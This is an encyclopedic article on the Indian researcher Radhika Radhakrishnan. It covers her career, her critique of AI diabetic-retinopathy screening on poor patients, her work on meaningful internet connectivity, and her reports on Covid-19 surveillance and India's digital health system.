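# Radhika Radhakrishnan: career and research on AI, health data and surveillance in India

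## Education and early career, to 2022

Radhika Radhakrishnan is an Indian researcher who studies how digital technologies affect women and gender minorities, mostly in India and mostly through interviews and fieldwork. She trained in computer science engineering and then women's studies, and worked for several digital rights organisations before starting a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Her Brookings profile, *Radhika Radhakrishnan*, lists her as an Ida M. Green Fellow in MIT's programme in History, Anthropology, and Science, Technology and Society (HASTS). She became known for her critique of "AI for social good", the claim by companies, charities and governments that AI products will solve problems of poverty and development. She has since written on surveillance during Covid-19, health data and police cameras.

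### From engineering to women's studies

Radhakrishnan earned a bachelor's degree in computer science engineering from the M.S. Ramaiah Institute of Technology in Bangalore, according to the speaker's note for *AI in Healthcare*, a talk she gave in 2019 at CITAPP, a technology policy centre in the same city. She then worked in the technology industry for two years. She told Dawn Walter that discrimination at work led her to feminist writing, in a November 2022 podcast interview titled *What data scientists can learn from feminist social scientists in India*.

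She also disagreed with what she had been taught. In her degree's courses on designing AI systems, teachers presented the systems as neutral, objective and unbiased, and nobody asked how they affected people once in use. By her account, Indian engineering students could not take a social science subject on the side, as American students can, so she had to enrol in a full master's degree to study one.

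Her early writing focused on the workplace. In an author's note, *Radhika Radhakrishnan*, on GenderIT, a site of the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), she introduced herself as someone who had recently quit a job in IT to pursue gender studies. Her article there, *Educating Women in Technology*, deals with women as workers in the industry and hardly at all with its products. It gives the example of Gayatri Buragohain of the non-profit Feminist Access to Technology, who offered science lessons to 45 girls from poor urban families, ten of whom stayed to the end of the year. It also reports that women made up 40.5 per cent of new recruits at the software company ThoughtWorks, against an average of 23 per cent in technology. Half the respondents to Radhakrishnan's own survey said their employer did not offer transport or security to women working late, though she warned readers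 that the sample was small. She proposed changes employers could make, such as flexible hours, safe transport home and better mentoring.

During her master's degree in women's studies at the Tata Institute of Social Sciences in Mumbai, she turned her attention to the technology itself. A course in feminist science studies gave her a way to re-examine the systems she had built as an undergraduate. For her dissertation, she first mapped where India was using AI and found it in fields ranging from agriculture to the military. She chose healthcare at least partly because her adviser, Asha Achuthan, specialised in it and in the medicalisation of women's bodies. Her fieldwork, in hospitals and clinics in southern India, dates from 2018, and she had the degree by September 2019.

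### Research posts, 2018 to 2022

In 2018 she also worked as a consultant to the secretariat of the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a United Nations forum where governments, companies and civil society groups discuss internet policy but do not make binding rules. That September she sent out a *Call for inputs* (2018) for the IGF's Best Practice Forum on Gender and Access, a working group open to outside contributors. She co-moderated the group's session in Paris in November (IGF, *IGF 2018 BPF Gender & Internet Governance*, 2018) and wrote the group's final report, *Impact of Supplementary Models of Connectivity in Enabling Meaningful Internet Access* (2018).

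The report covers ways of getting people online where the big telecom companies provide no service: networks that a community builds and often owns, public WiFi, and internet service over unused television frequencies. Contributors thought such schemes could suit women better than the mainstream networks, but Radhakrishnan found very few designed with women in mind. She also warned that a woman with a leading post in a community network is sometimes a "proxy" for the men in her family. The main weakness of the evidence is that the group gathered most of it through online surveys, virtual meetings and a mailing list, which women without internet access are least likely to take part in.

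She consulted for the Women's Rights Programme of the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Radhika Radhakrishnan*, a profile from her later time at the Web Foundation. APC is an international network of organisations that work on internet access and rights. According to its *Women's Rights Programme*, the programme aims to get women and people of diverse sexualities and genders to shape the internet as well as use it. Its work consists of research, training, policy advocacy and movement building.

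By mid-2019 she was a programme officer in New Delhi at the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian non-profit that researches internet policy, where she worked on feminist approaches to regulating AI. The job drew directly on her dissertation. In July 2019 she chaired a session on the ethics of medical AI at a roundtable in which the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay took part. The Centre's *Emerging AI technology in health care in India, health equity and justice* describes the event. She then moved to the Internet Democracy Project in Delhi, where she wrote reports on Covid-19 surveillance and health data. The project, which Anja Kovacs directed, does research and advocacy on what the internet means for democracy and social justice, according to the profile *Dr Anja Kovacs* in Internet Policy Review.

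Her last job before MIT was as gender research manager at the World Wide Web Foundation. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, and Rosemary Leith founded it in 2009 to make the internet safer and more accessible (TechRadar, *World Wide Web Foundation closes, says "mission accomplished"*). The foundation has since closed. Berners-Lee and Leith (2024) announced in a public letter that it would shut at the end of that September, freeing Berners-Lee to focus on Solid, his project to give people control of their own data.

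The foundation worked with the Alliance for Affordable Internet, a coalition of governments, companies and civil society groups that wanted cheaper broadband, to estimate how much money was lost because women were offline. The Web Foundation's *Costs of Exclusion Report* (2021) found that men were 21 per cent more likely than women to be online worldwide and 52 per cent more likely in the least developed countries, and that governments were losing hundreds of billions of dollars as a result. Radhakrishnan had a modest part in the estimate. The Alliance for Affordable Internet's *The Costs of Exclusion* (2021) credits her with comments and suggestions, and two colleagues, Rodríguez Pulgarín and Woodhouse, thank her for comments and analysis in their follow-up on Asia. She then wrote a chapter with them, *Enabling Women's Digital Participation* (Radhakrishnan, Rodríguez Pulgarín and Woodhouse,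 2023), which was published after she had left the foundation.

In 2022, she hoped to found an action research centre in India after her doctorate rather than pursue a career in policy. She told Walter that lawyers and desk analysis dominate Indian policy work, leaving little room for social scientists or the grassroots methods they train in.

### Three concepts

Radhakrishnan places her work in feminist technoscience, the study of how gender and power shape science and technology, and are shaped by them. For example, she and her colleagues cite Preeti Mudliar's 2018 study of public WiFi in Indian villages. The hotspots were open to everyone, but women told Mudliar that it was disreputable to be seen near one. One woman who tried the free service at a village internet centre never went back after a man made snide remarks and stood watching her. Men used the WiFi, but women had only heard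 of it, so a technology meant to widen access didn't reach the people who had the least.

*Experiments with Social Good*, Radhakrishnan's 2021 article, takes up the dispute over whether technology is neutral. Scholars such as Rosalind Petchesky and Michelle Stanworth held that a technology can empower or disempower depending on its setting, so feminists should challenge the power relations rather than the device. Langdon Winner thought that technologies can be political in themselves. Radhakrishnan agrees with Winner insofar as she rejects neutrality, and she does so for a practical reason, because treating AI as a finished, neutral product lets the people who designed it escape scrutiny. Her view would make the decision to put the hotspot in a public place full of men part of the technology and the planner answerable for it, whereas someone who considered the router neutral could blame the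 men around it.

Radhakrishnan also draws on standpoint epistemology, the philosopher Sandra Harding's view that people in oppressed positions can know things about a system that those in power miss. The proxies in the 2018 report are an example. When a woman holds the title of head of a community network but her brother makes the decisions, a donor who counts women leaders sees equality, while she knows from experience that it is missing. Harding's view gives a researcher good reason to ask her. It does not settle what to do when two women in the same village disagree, and Radhakrishnan herself quotes a warning from Revi Sterling, a specialist in technology and development, against those who "view the poor as a virtuous monolith".

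In participatory research, researchers and the people they study decide the questions, methods and outputs together. In an ordinary survey on street safety, the researcher might decide to ask residents about lighting. In a participatory one, the women of the neighbourhood might say that the problem is the last bus, choose to record their own journeys, and want the results presented as a petition to the bus company. Radhakrishnan usually speaks of participatory action research, which adds the aim of changing something. This approach follows fairly naturally from Harding: if residents know things the researcher does not, they should have a say before the questionnaire is written. Radhakrishnan's work up to 2022 was mostly interviews and policy analysis, and she took up participatory research in earnest only at MIT.

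### Meaningful connectivity

The chapter she wrote with Rodríguez Pulgarín and Woodhouse appeared in Arora, Raman and König's *Feminist Futures of Work* (2023), an open-access collection on women and the digital economy. The chapter begins by criticizing the usual measure of internet use, the share of people who have been online in the past three months, which counts a student with fast broadband at home the same as a farmer who borrowed a phone once in that period.

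Radhakrishnan and colleagues propose a stricter test, which the Alliance for Affordable Internet had introduced in 2020. A person has meaningful connectivity if she has speeds like those of a 4G mobile network, owns a smartphone, goes online every day, and can do so from an unlimited connection at home, at work or at a place of study. Their illustration is two women who sell mangoes online in the same Indonesian town. Heny can use the WiFi at her office to post good photographs, Rinie has only a mobile connection, and Heny sells three times as much in a day as Rinie does in a week. (Heny also has a full-time job with the WiFi provider, so the connection may not be the only thing in her favour.)

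The alliance used the test in surveys in nine low- and middle-income countries in 2021. On average, 43 per cent of people used the internet, but only 10 per cent were meaningfully connected. The gap columns below give the percentage by which women's share would have to grow to equal men's.

| Country | Online: men / women | Gap | Meaningfully connected: men / women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia | 67% / 64% | 5% | 34% / 19% | 76% |
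| Ghana | 51% / 34% | 51% | 8% / 5% | 73% |
| India | 28% / 11% | 155% | 10% / 3% | 192% |
| Indonesia | 46% / 41% | 12% | 13% / 10% | 23% |
| Kenya | 59% / 41% | 43% | 14% / 8% | 85% |
| Mozambique | 35% / 30% | 17% | 4% / 3% | 56% |
| Nigeria | 50% / 37% | 36% | 15% / 7% | 116% |
| Rwanda | 15% / 8% | 88% | 0.5% / 0.1% | 230% |
| South Africa | 73% / 70% | 5% | 16% / 12% | 36% |

Colombia is the best case for the new measure. The gap between men and women in internet use there is small, but about half of the men online had a meaningful connection, compared with only about three in ten of the women online. Expressed as a ratio, the gap is wider for meaningful connection than for internet use in all nine countries. In percentage points, it is wider only in Colombia and, barely, in South Africa, and narrower in the other seven. A ratio is arguably fairer where so few people of either sex have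 a good connection, but it also makes a difference of less than half a percentage point in Rwanda a gap of 230 per cent. The Rwandan figures are doubtful anyway, because the chapter's text puts 22 per cent of the population online, which is impossible if the shares are 15 per cent of men and 8 per cent of women.

Women with better connections used the internet more for work and study. Nearly all the women online had contacted family or friends, whatever their connection. Of those with meaningful connectivity, 51 per cent had taken a class online, compared with 34 per cent of those with basic access, and 60 per cent had bought something, compared with 35 per cent. The differences were largest for activities involving money or training. The survey cannot show that better connections caused these differences, because a woman who can pay for a smartphone and unlimited data is probably better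 off to begin with. The three authors acknowledge that education matters as well.

The rest of their argument concerns obstacles that better infrastructure alone would not remove. Here the chapter draws on Radhakrishnan's earlier work, including a quotation from the Paris session she had co-moderated. Some Indian villages have banned women and girls from using mobile phones. Rural women were 14 per cent more likely than rural men to say that cost limited their time online. Poorer families often spend what they have on educating sons, a point Buragohain had made to Radhakrishnan years before. A woman may be unable to use a welfare payment sent to her phone if a landlord or a relative controls the account. Radhakrishnan and her colleagues therefore want governments to set targets for speed, devices, data and frequency of use, and to address the social and economic barriers as well.

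Their test counts none of those barriers, and they do not resolve this difficulty. A woman with her own smartphone and fast WiFi at home is meaningfully connected by this definition even if her husband reads every message she sends. The 2018 IGF report defined meaningful connection much more broadly, as an affordable connection good enough to let the user take part in public life and exercise her rights, whether on her own device or in a public library. The Internet Society's *What's the Gender Digital Divide?* uses a similarly broad definition that includes digital skills and a supportive social environment. These definitions are closer to what Radhakrishnan cares about, but they would be hard to measure in a survey, and the narrow test at least produces a number that a ministry can be held to.

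## The study of AI diagnosis in southern India, 2018–2021

In 2021 Catalyst, a journal of feminist research on science and technology, published *Experiments with Social Good*, which grew out of Radhakrishnan's master's dissertation and her work at the Centre for Internet and Society. The article is about hospitals in southern India that were trying out AI diagnosis on poor patients. Supporters called this "AI for social good", arguing that rural India has too few doctors and software could do part of their work. Radhakrishnan argues that the companies and private hospitals benefited most, because they used the patients to develop a product.

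### Studying up

Radhakrishnan did the fieldwork in 2018 in Bengaluru, where the technology companies are, and in Madurai and the nearby town of Thiruppuvanam, whose hospitals and clinics were among the few then testing AI diagnosis. She held 22 interviews, in English and Tamil, with 21 men and 7 women. The interviewees included six data scientists from six companies, seven senior hospital staff, five paramedical workers, two investors, two health activists and four patients. She also toured two hospitals and a rural health centre, and read government policy documents on AI from 2017 to 2021. She does not name the companies and hospitals whose staff she interviewed.

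Anthropologists call research on people more powerful than the researcher "studying up", a phrase that goes back to Laura Nader in 1972. Researchers who do it usually struggle to get access. Radhakrishnan told Walter that some companies turned her down, and others let her speak to an engineer only with a public relations officer in the room, who ruled out questions as confidential or proprietary. Interviewees talked down to her, and a senior doctor stalked and solicited her. She got further by offering anonymity and by going through union and grassroots workers, who had contacts inside the companies. Several company employees then told her that they were worried about what their own labs were building. These methods probably tilted the sample towards critics, since engineers with concerns had more reason to talk in secret.

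### One scan, two purposes

Her main example is screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage that diabetes does to the retina. The condition can cause blindness and often has no early symptoms, so doctors want to photograph the eyes of people with diabetes regularly. In the system she observed, villagers went to a "vision centre", a small clinic that served 25 to 30 villages and had no resident doctor. One doctor at a base hospital oversaw eight centres, gave diagnoses by video link and visited each one once a month.

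At the clinics testing the AI, a patient's scan went through these steps:

1. An auxiliary nurse took six photographs, three of each retina, with an AI-enabled camera.
2. The algorithm graded them for signs of retinopathy.
3. The clinic sent the photographs to the base hospital, where a human grader assessed them under standard clinical guidelines and compared the two results.
4. If the results matched, the hospital confirmed the diagnosis and gave it to the patient.
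5. If they differed, a doctor reviewed the case, and staff entered the correction into the algorithm's system as feedback.

When a patient came for a diagnosis, the company got a graded image and, whenever the results differed, a labelled mistake to learn from, at almost no cost beyond the care the hospital was already giving. Radhakrishnan therefore calls the arrangement experimentation. She compares it with the drug trials that American pharmaceutical companies have run in India, in which poor people took part because they had no other way to get treatment. India suited the AI companies for similar reasons: data was cheap to collect, regulation was weak and the population was varied. One hospital director told her that his partner company wanted to train its software on forms of retinopathy that are not seen in the United States.

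The comparison with drug trials, which put an untested substance into someone's body, is only partly fair. In this study a human graded every image and a doctor settled every disagreement, so the medical risk was probably little higher than in ordinary telemedicine. Radhakrishnan replies that tools at this stage seldom leave evidence of harm, so critics need another standard. She borrows one from the American political scientist Virginia Eubanks, who asks whether a tool gives poor people more control over their lives and whether anyone would tolerate it if it were aimed at people who are not poor. Well-off patients at teaching hospitals do let researchers use their scans, but they can usually go elsewhere for care.

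### Spectacular technology and public healthcare

Radhakrishnan takes the term "sick-poor" from Purendra Prasad, who uses it for poor people in India cut off from adequate healthcare. The activists she interviewed described them as stuck between a public system that does not work and a private industry that preys on them. She draws on the social theorist Ashis Nandy to explain why AI appeals to governments in this situation. Nandy wrote in 1988 that independent India had given a central place to "spectacular technology", meaning impressive technology that wins political support whether or not it meets the need. He wrote that the middle classes trusted it to solve their political problems.

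She gives the example of the Wadhwani Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit with funding from the Gates Foundation, which was developing a smartphone app to estimate a newborn's weight from a three-dimensional model. A cheap, accurate scale would do the same job. The activist Vijay Seethappa objected more broadly that if doctors will not work in remote clinics, the first thing to ask is why. India can train 67,000 doctors a year, but activists told her that degrees are expensive and that government policy makes private practice more attractive. Another activist, Akhila Vasan, said that higher-level private facilities get far more resources than basic public clinics, which drives patients to seek costlier care. The state of Telangana adopted Microsoft's AI eye screening for a public child health programme in 2017.

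Radhakrishnan concludes that AI channels resources away from public healthcare. This is the weakest of her three main arguments, because it is a claim about budgets and the article contains no budget figures. The Telangana case shows a government adopting AI but not whether it gave anything up to do so, and some of the projects' funding was private and might never have reached public clinics. She makes a stronger case for a more modest point, that AI lets governments and donors treat the shortage of rural doctors as something that can't be changed.

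### The women who run the cameras

Her second argument is about the technicians, known as mid-level ophthalmic personnel, who scanned the patients. The hospital recruited young women straight from school, at 17 or 18, on five-year contracts. They already tested eyesight, assisted doctors, cleaned and kept the records, and they did the AI scans as well without extra pay. Their wages went into bank accounts, and they needed the agreement of their parents or senior medical staff to withdraw money. A doctor told her that the posts were for women because "women are more compassionate than men", and that the work saved them from a life of marriage and farm labour. The people designing the systems were mostly men, and on one company's project women made up 15 to 20 per cent of the team.

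The hospital already paid all these technicians the same whatever they did, so AI added work to the job but did not create the unfairness. The amount of added work is unclear because Radhakrishnan did not time the scans or check whether the software saved effort elsewhere. Her description of pay covers only one hospital and its vision centres, but the general problem remains. According to CNA's *From coughs to X-rays* (2026), spreading AI through rural India still depends on fitting it into "already stretched workers' routines".

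Caste, India's hereditary social hierarchy, may well affect who takes such jobs and who depends on such clinics. Radhakrishnan did not collect data on it because she found the subject too sensitive to raise as a researcher from a dominant caste. The article still describes the AI healthcare industry as largely upper-caste, though her interviews cannot establish this. She was more outspoken a year later in Walter's *An interview with Radhika Radhakrishnan*, the edited text of their podcast. She complained of a "huge silence" about caste in the West, said that Indians who emigrate take caste with them, and recommended B. R. Ambedkar's *Annihilation of Caste* as a starting point.

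### Consent and responsibility for errors

Patients signed a form allowing the clinic to send their data to the base hospital to train the algorithm. Radhakrishnan watched one patient ask for a photocopy to take home to a child who could read English. The nurse refused and suggested the Tamil version. The patient read it but did not know what it said when Radhakrishnan asked. She told Walter that most of the patients could not read or write, but this one could, so evidently somebody has to explain the form as well as translate it.

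Nobody more senior seems to have made sure of that. A data scientist told Radhakrishnan that his company gave the forms to its partner hospitals, many of which "did not care about it", and that he had never seen how they used them. He also thought explanations were not critical, since patients might misunderstand and panic. The chief medical officer of a hospital chain took everybody's signing as proof that patients accepted the technology. Radhakrishnan points out that many of them would otherwise have had no care.

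She also asked who would be responsible if the AI made a wrong diagnosis, and the seven medical practitioners had no agreed answer. The chief medical officer called it a "million-dollar question". An ophthalmologist appealed to the good intentions of everyone involved.

Four patients are very few for a study that draws on Harding's standpoint epistemology, but this third argument relies mainly on what doctors and engineers said about their own practice. They had no reason to make themselves look careless, so their statements are good evidence even from a small sample, at least about the organisations they worked for.

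### Her remedies

Radhakrishnan wants developers to ask "What problems can AI solve?" instead of "How can AI solve this problem?" Read literally, the new question still starts with AI. She put it better to Walter when she said to ask which problems need solving, then whether AI can solve them, and then whether there is a better way. For weighing babies, the better way is the scale. She added that she is not against all technology and that AI can help with some social problems. She gives no view on risks from advanced AI in the article, her policy work on algorithms or the interview.

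Based on her findings, Radhakrishnan also proposes that teams include women and social scientists, and decide what to build together with the communities concerned. She argues that, from the start of data collection, the law should settle who is liable for errors, penalise failures of consent and guarantee care to patients who refuse AI.

She also wants hospitals to declare all their trials and to keep test sites physically separate from treatment sites. Health activists unsuccessfully demanded this for clinical trials during debates on a 2017 bill in the state of Karnataka, and Radhakrishnan extends the demand to algorithms. With separate sites, patients would at least know that something other than treatment is going on.

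The drawback is that testing in ordinary clinics is how weak products are detected. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues (2025) tested commercial algorithms on 250 people with diabetes in and around Chandigarh, in northern India. One product with approval from the American regulator was withdrawn after interim results showed too many false alarms. Another reported retinopathy in 89 per cent of eyes, when human graders found it in 27 per cent. The team obtained consent, left patients' routine care unchanged and kept the test images out of the algorithms' training. Those three rules would meet most of Radhakrishnan's objections without requiring a second building, provided that someone explained the consent form to patients.

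### Four thresholds for regulation

The article also repeats a test from a policy brief, *Towards Algorithmic Transparency* (Radhakrishnan and Sinha, 2020), which the Centre for Internet and Society produced with support from Google and Facebook. The brief sets out four questions for regulators. Radhakrishnan and Sinha are concerned about models whose reasoning nobody can check, and they cite one that seemed to show that pneumonia patients did better if they also had asthma. This was true in the data, but only because patients with asthma noticed their symptoms early and hospitals treated them faster. A doctor who trusted the model might have withdrawn the treatment that was helping them.

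The table applies the questions to a retinal screening tool and, for comparison, to an imaginary program that predicts which patients will miss their appointments.

| Question | Retinal screening tool | Missed-appointment program |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a vast disparity between the user and the person affected? | Yes. The clinic uses it and the patient suffers from a mistake. | Yes, for the same reason. |
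| Does the AI model or predict human behaviour? | Not literally, but the brief also counts systems that clearly affect decisions about people. | Yes. |
| Is harm to people likely, or potentially severe? | Yes. A missed case can end in blindness. | Probably not. |
| Is there no reliable way for a human to check the decision afterwards? | There is one. A doctor can grade the same photograph. | There is one. Staff can ring the patient. |

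A single "yes" means the system needs more transparency according to the brief, and more regulatory scrutiny according to the article. Under both, regulators should restrict or prohibit the system until there is reliable evidence of an adequate solution. This rule puts the eye test and the appointment program in the same class. In medicine, the first question alone covers nearly every tool, because the person operating a diagnostic tool is rarely the patient. The test is therefore a poor way to distinguish risky medical tools from ordinary ones.

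Radhakrishnan and Sinha draw finer distinctions in the brief's final recommendations. They advise auditing all deployed AI, whatever the answers, but prohibiting opaque systems only where decisions depend on the output and no human can reliably review them. This makes the fourth question the most important. A regulator could simply ask how bad a mistake would be and who would catch it. The retinal tool would then pass fairly easily in the clinics Radhakrishnan visited, where a human graded every scan, but would need much stronger evidence if a clinic used it alone.

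### Later evidence from eye screening

Radhakrishnan did not measure whether the tools were accurate or whether patients' sight improved. The most favourable evidence on accuracy since then comes from Tamil Nadu, where Aravind Eye Hospitals had used a Google algorithm to screen more than 600,000 people. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) compared the algorithm's results for a random sample of 4,537 patients from 45 sites with the judgement of American ophthalmologists. The algorithm identified 97.0 per cent of patients with severe or worse retinopathy (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 96.4 per cent of those without it (its specificity). It rated the four severe cases it missed as moderate, which still led to a referral.

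Staff of the developer and the hospital group carried out this study and excluded images on which the three graders could not agree, which were presumably harder to grade. The algorithm also classed 21 per cent of the photographs as unreadable, compared with 13 per cent for the human graders. Even so, Brant and colleagues estimate that at least 22,200 people with severe disease have received referrals since 2019. Without treatment, about half of eyes with the most advanced form go blind within five years. Some of these patients would have been diagnosed without AI, since ophthalmologists also reviewed cases at many of the sites, and the study does not follow them into treatment. But a benefit close to this scale is hard to reconcile with Radhakrishnan's claim that such tools generally bring the sick-poor no gain.

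The results from public clinics in the north were much worse. Of the three algorithms that Duggal and colleagues finished testing, the best found 68 per cent of eyes with retinopathy. After its maker adjusted it, the team installed it at a rural health centre in Punjab, where it found 79 per cent of the cases that needed a referral but only 26.5 per cent of those with diabetic macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. Most of the people referred seem not to have seen an eye doctor. The team reached 28 of the 64 by phone, and nine had seen one. Eleven of the other 19 said that it was harvest season. This low follow-up is the strongest support for Radhakrishnan's view that poor patients need much more than a diagnosis, although it does not show that money for AI was taken from anyone's treatment.

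AI might still help by bringing screening closer to people. In a trial with 600 participants in rural Punjab, Chauhan, Vale and colleagues (2025), in *Reach and implementation of human and AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening models*, found that 40 per cent of eligible people declined screening by human graders at a health centre, while 13 per cent declined AI screening at home. In a third group, which was offered counselling but no screening, 13 per cent also declined, so distance, rather than the AI, seems to explain most of the difference. The trial is also relevant to a question Vasan had asked Radhakrishnan, about the point of an AI scanner in a place with no electricity. Power cuts and voltage swings damaged equipment at the health facilities, but the AI ran offline on a smartphone, and the team used spare batteries.

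A trial in Tanzania provides better evidence that AI helps get patients to a specialist. Among 2,378 people at 24 hospitals, 35.9 per cent of those who needed a referral after AI-supported screening attended a specialist clinic within eight weeks, compared with 18.2 per cent after standard screening (LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026)). The likely reason, according to the review *Health Economic Considerations for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, is that patients get the result at once and staff can counsel them immediately. Indian clinics could do the same, but reports in the Punjab trial took up to a week, so the advantage was lost.

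Indian regulation has also changed since Radhakrishnan described the field as unregulated, and at least some medical AI now goes through official approval. In November 2026 the Central Drugs Standard Control Organisation, the national regulator of drugs and medical devices, approved an AI tool that screens premature babies for a different retinal disease (India Education Diary's *India approves world's first regulatory-approved AI for ROP screening* (2026)). Product approval alone does not determine what a nurse must explain before a patient signs, or who is responsible for a wrong diagnosis.

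## Covid-19 surveillance and health data at the Internet Democracy Project, 2020–2021

Radhakrishnan wrote two long reports at the Internet Democracy Project, one on surveillance during the Covid-19 lockdown and one on India's digital health system. In both, she takes the view, which she calls "bodies as data", that the law should protect people's data as part of their bodies instead of treating it as a resource to trade.

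### Data as a resource and data as a body

Governments and companies often compare data to oil. In *I took Allah’s name and stepped out* (2020), Radhakrishnan traces the idea to cybernetics, which treated information as separate from the medium that carries it and able to move between media. On this view, a medical record or a location trail is separate from the person it describes. Someone can copy it, sell it or combine it with other records, and the worst that can happen is a breach of privacy. She thinks this view hides the power relations between those who collect data and the people they collect it about. It also makes data look objective, so officials believe the record over the person.

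The legal argument comes from Irma van der Ploeg, a biometrics researcher whom Radhakrishnan credits. In 2003 van der Ploeg questioned whether an iris or finger scan is information about a body or has become part of the body under surveillance. She later pointed out that the law protects bodies and data under different policies, and that stricter criteria would apply to misusing such data if it counted as a violation of bodily integrity. Anja Kovacs and her co-authors had already used similar ideas to criticise Indian data policy. Radhakrishnan's own contribution is mostly evidence of how people experience surveillance.

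The approach would change the rules on consent in particular. In *Health Data as Wealth* (2021), Radhakrishnan follows Kovacs and Tripti Jain in arguing that consent should be a continuing negotiation, in which a person can refuse or ask for different terms, rather than a single click on "I agree".

Neither report says exactly which data would count as part of the body. An iris scan clearly would, but insurers can also use records of a neighbourhood's water supply to guess at a resident's health, and those are hard to see as part of anyone's body. Bodily integrity also has exceptions, such as when states confine people during epidemics. Treating data as part of the body would raise the standard that surveillance has to meet, but someone would still have to define that standard.

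### Interviews under lockdown

For the Covid-19 report, Radhakrishnan conducted 25 interviews by phone or online between April and July 2020, in English and Hindi. She spoke to Muslims, trans and queer people, migrant labourers, unions of delivery and health workers, and activists, among others. She found participants through acquaintances and feminist networks, then asked people to suggest others. Because the lockdown prevented in-person interviews, she missed many people without phones, who by her account were among the worst affected. Activists sometimes spoke on their behalf, and she used press reports to fill other gaps. The study is therefore good evidence that certain harms happened, but a poor guide to how common they were.

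The title is a quotation from Salma, a nurse in a mostly Muslim area of Jharkhand that police had sealed off. One evening a family asked her to help with a birth in which the mother or child might die. No ambulance could get in. She slipped past a barricade and walked to the house in the dark, keeping close to the footpath to hide from police drones. Radhakrishnan uses the story to show that a camera can control people's movements with no officer present. But there were officers at the barricades, and Salma said that people feared them as well as the drones, so removing the drones would have solved only part of her problem.

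The report also covers many other technologies. A later policy brief, *Protecting bodies and rights in disease surveillance during COVID-19 in India*, makes 11 recommendations, eight of them about particular measures.

| Measure | What interviewees or the press described | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Phone location tracing and public lists | Governments published names and phone numbers. | Do not publish personal data collected to trace disease. |
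| Quarantine Watch app, Karnataka | People in home quarantine had to send a selfie with their location every hour. After two warnings, a missed selfie meant a police case and a mass quarantine centre. | Do not collect data that puts some groups at risk and is not strictly necessary. |
| Drones | Residents went without medicine because they were afraid to go out. | Tell the people affected what the drones are for. |
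| Apps for reporting neighbours | Rajasthan's app revealed the names and numbers of infected people. | Keep such data and tools away from dominant communities. |
| Ghar Ghar Nigrani app, Punjab | Community health workers got 4 rupees for a form that took 15 minutes. Migrants beat one worker who had to record their arrival. | Do not make the app compulsory. Give workers who use it phones, training and pay. |
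| Jharkhand Corona Sahayata app | Stranded migrants needed a selfie to claim 1,000 rupees. The app rejected a man who had grown a beard since his identity photograph. | Offer a way to claim without technology. |
| Aadhaar, the national identity number, and the contact-tracing app Aarogya Setu | A patient in Bangalore died after two hospitals refused him without Aadhaar details. Delivery companies made drivers install the app. | Do not require either for essential services. |
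| Helplines for domestic violence | Women with shared phones were afraid of leaving a record of the call. | Offer ways to report violence without technology. |

The other three recommendations are for social media platforms to check facts and flag misleading posts, for the state to hand out safety gear and stop treating breaches of the rules as crimes, and for data protection policy to cover harms to the body. Only the last depends on the bodies-as-data approach, and it is the vaguest of the 11. An ordinary privacy lawyer could support nearly all the rest on the ground that the measures were unnecessary or disproportionate. The advice on drones is too weak for Salma's case, because an exemption for health workers would have got her to the birth sooner and knowing the drones' purpose would not.

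### Salim's phone

In March 2020 the Tablighi Jamaat, an Islamic missionary movement, held a gathering at a mosque in the Nizamuddin area of Delhi. The government blamed it for the country's largest spike in cases, a claim that a group of Indian scientists rejected. Police reportedly used mobile phone data to find people who had been nearby, and several states published lists of names. In *Embodied surveillance during COVID-19 in India*, Radhakrishnan tells the story of a Kashmiri Muslim, whom she calls Salim, who was on one of these lists. She writes that the list had around 650 people, but in the longer report Salim remembers 850 names besides his own.

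Salim said that he had not attended and had been about five kilometres away. Once his name was public, police and health officials called him every day. They asked for his travel history and passport number, and went looking for him at an address where he no longer lived. He shut himself in for 15 days, then took a test because he feared the police would open a case against him if he refused. While he waited for the result, a van carrying officials pulled up outside his home, and he assumed they had come to take him away. They were looking for someone else, and his test was negative. Someone advised him to leave his phone at home whenever he went out. He told Radhakrishnan, "I think they kept a watch on me."

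Radhakrishnan argues that "data privacy" is too narrow a term for this kind of harm, and the case largely supports her. A wrong entry in a list kept a healthy man indoors and made him afraid of a knock at the door. He had more reason to be afraid than most, because Kashmir had been through years of surveillance and a record internet shutdown. But the case fits van der Ploeg's theory awkwardly. The location record was false, or at least much too imprecise, and it is odd to call false information about a man part of his body. The harm came from what officials could do to him because of it. A rule against publishing the list would have spared him a good deal, and a private phone call, which he said he had wanted, could have cleared up the mistake.

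### Disease surveillance in an emergency

Radhakrishnan accepts that some surveillance may be necessary in an epidemic. The best argument for using phone data is that people can pass on a virus before they feel ill and cannot name the strangers they sat beside on a train. Swarna Rajagopalan, one of her interviewees, thought people would report their contacts if the state trusted them, but conceded that some tracing might still be needed when she did not know where a delivery worker had been.

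Radhakrishnan's alternative relies on care and trust. She points to India's tuberculosis programme, in which a local health worker watches patients take their medicine, and to HIV protocols that keep names secret and include counselling. Two other interviewees, Nikita Sonavane and Ameya Bokil, suggested that the state announce where an infected person had been and promise not to prosecute anyone who came forward. This would have worked well for people like Salim, but it would work less well for a fast-moving disease if few people came forward. The tuberculosis comparison doesn't address that problem, because those patients have already been diagnosed.

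Her main example of trust is Kerala, where the state government set up community kitchens and people were more willing to stay in quarantine. But she also reports that the state announced phone tracking of people in quarantine, that its police posted drone footage on social media, and that patrols of local men assaulted people with sticks. Because Kerala used surveillance too, its example may show that trust helps, but not that trust makes surveillance unnecessary.

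The brief's recommendations would still allow confidential phone tracing by health officials, which seems right. However, they do not cover who should authorise it, how long it may last or when officials must delete the data, all of which a health ministry would have to decide in the next epidemic.

### The digital health system

Prime Minister Narendra Modi launched the National Digital Health Mission in August 2020. As Radhakrishnan describes the plans, it was meant to work like this:

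1. A patient registers for a Health ID, using a phone number or Aadhaar.
2. Hospitals, laboratories and health apps store the records they create on their own systems.
3. The Health ID links these records into one personal history.
4. A doctor or insurer who wants to see the history sends a request, and an electronic "consent manager" asks the patient.
5. If the patient agrees, the record is available to whoever asked.

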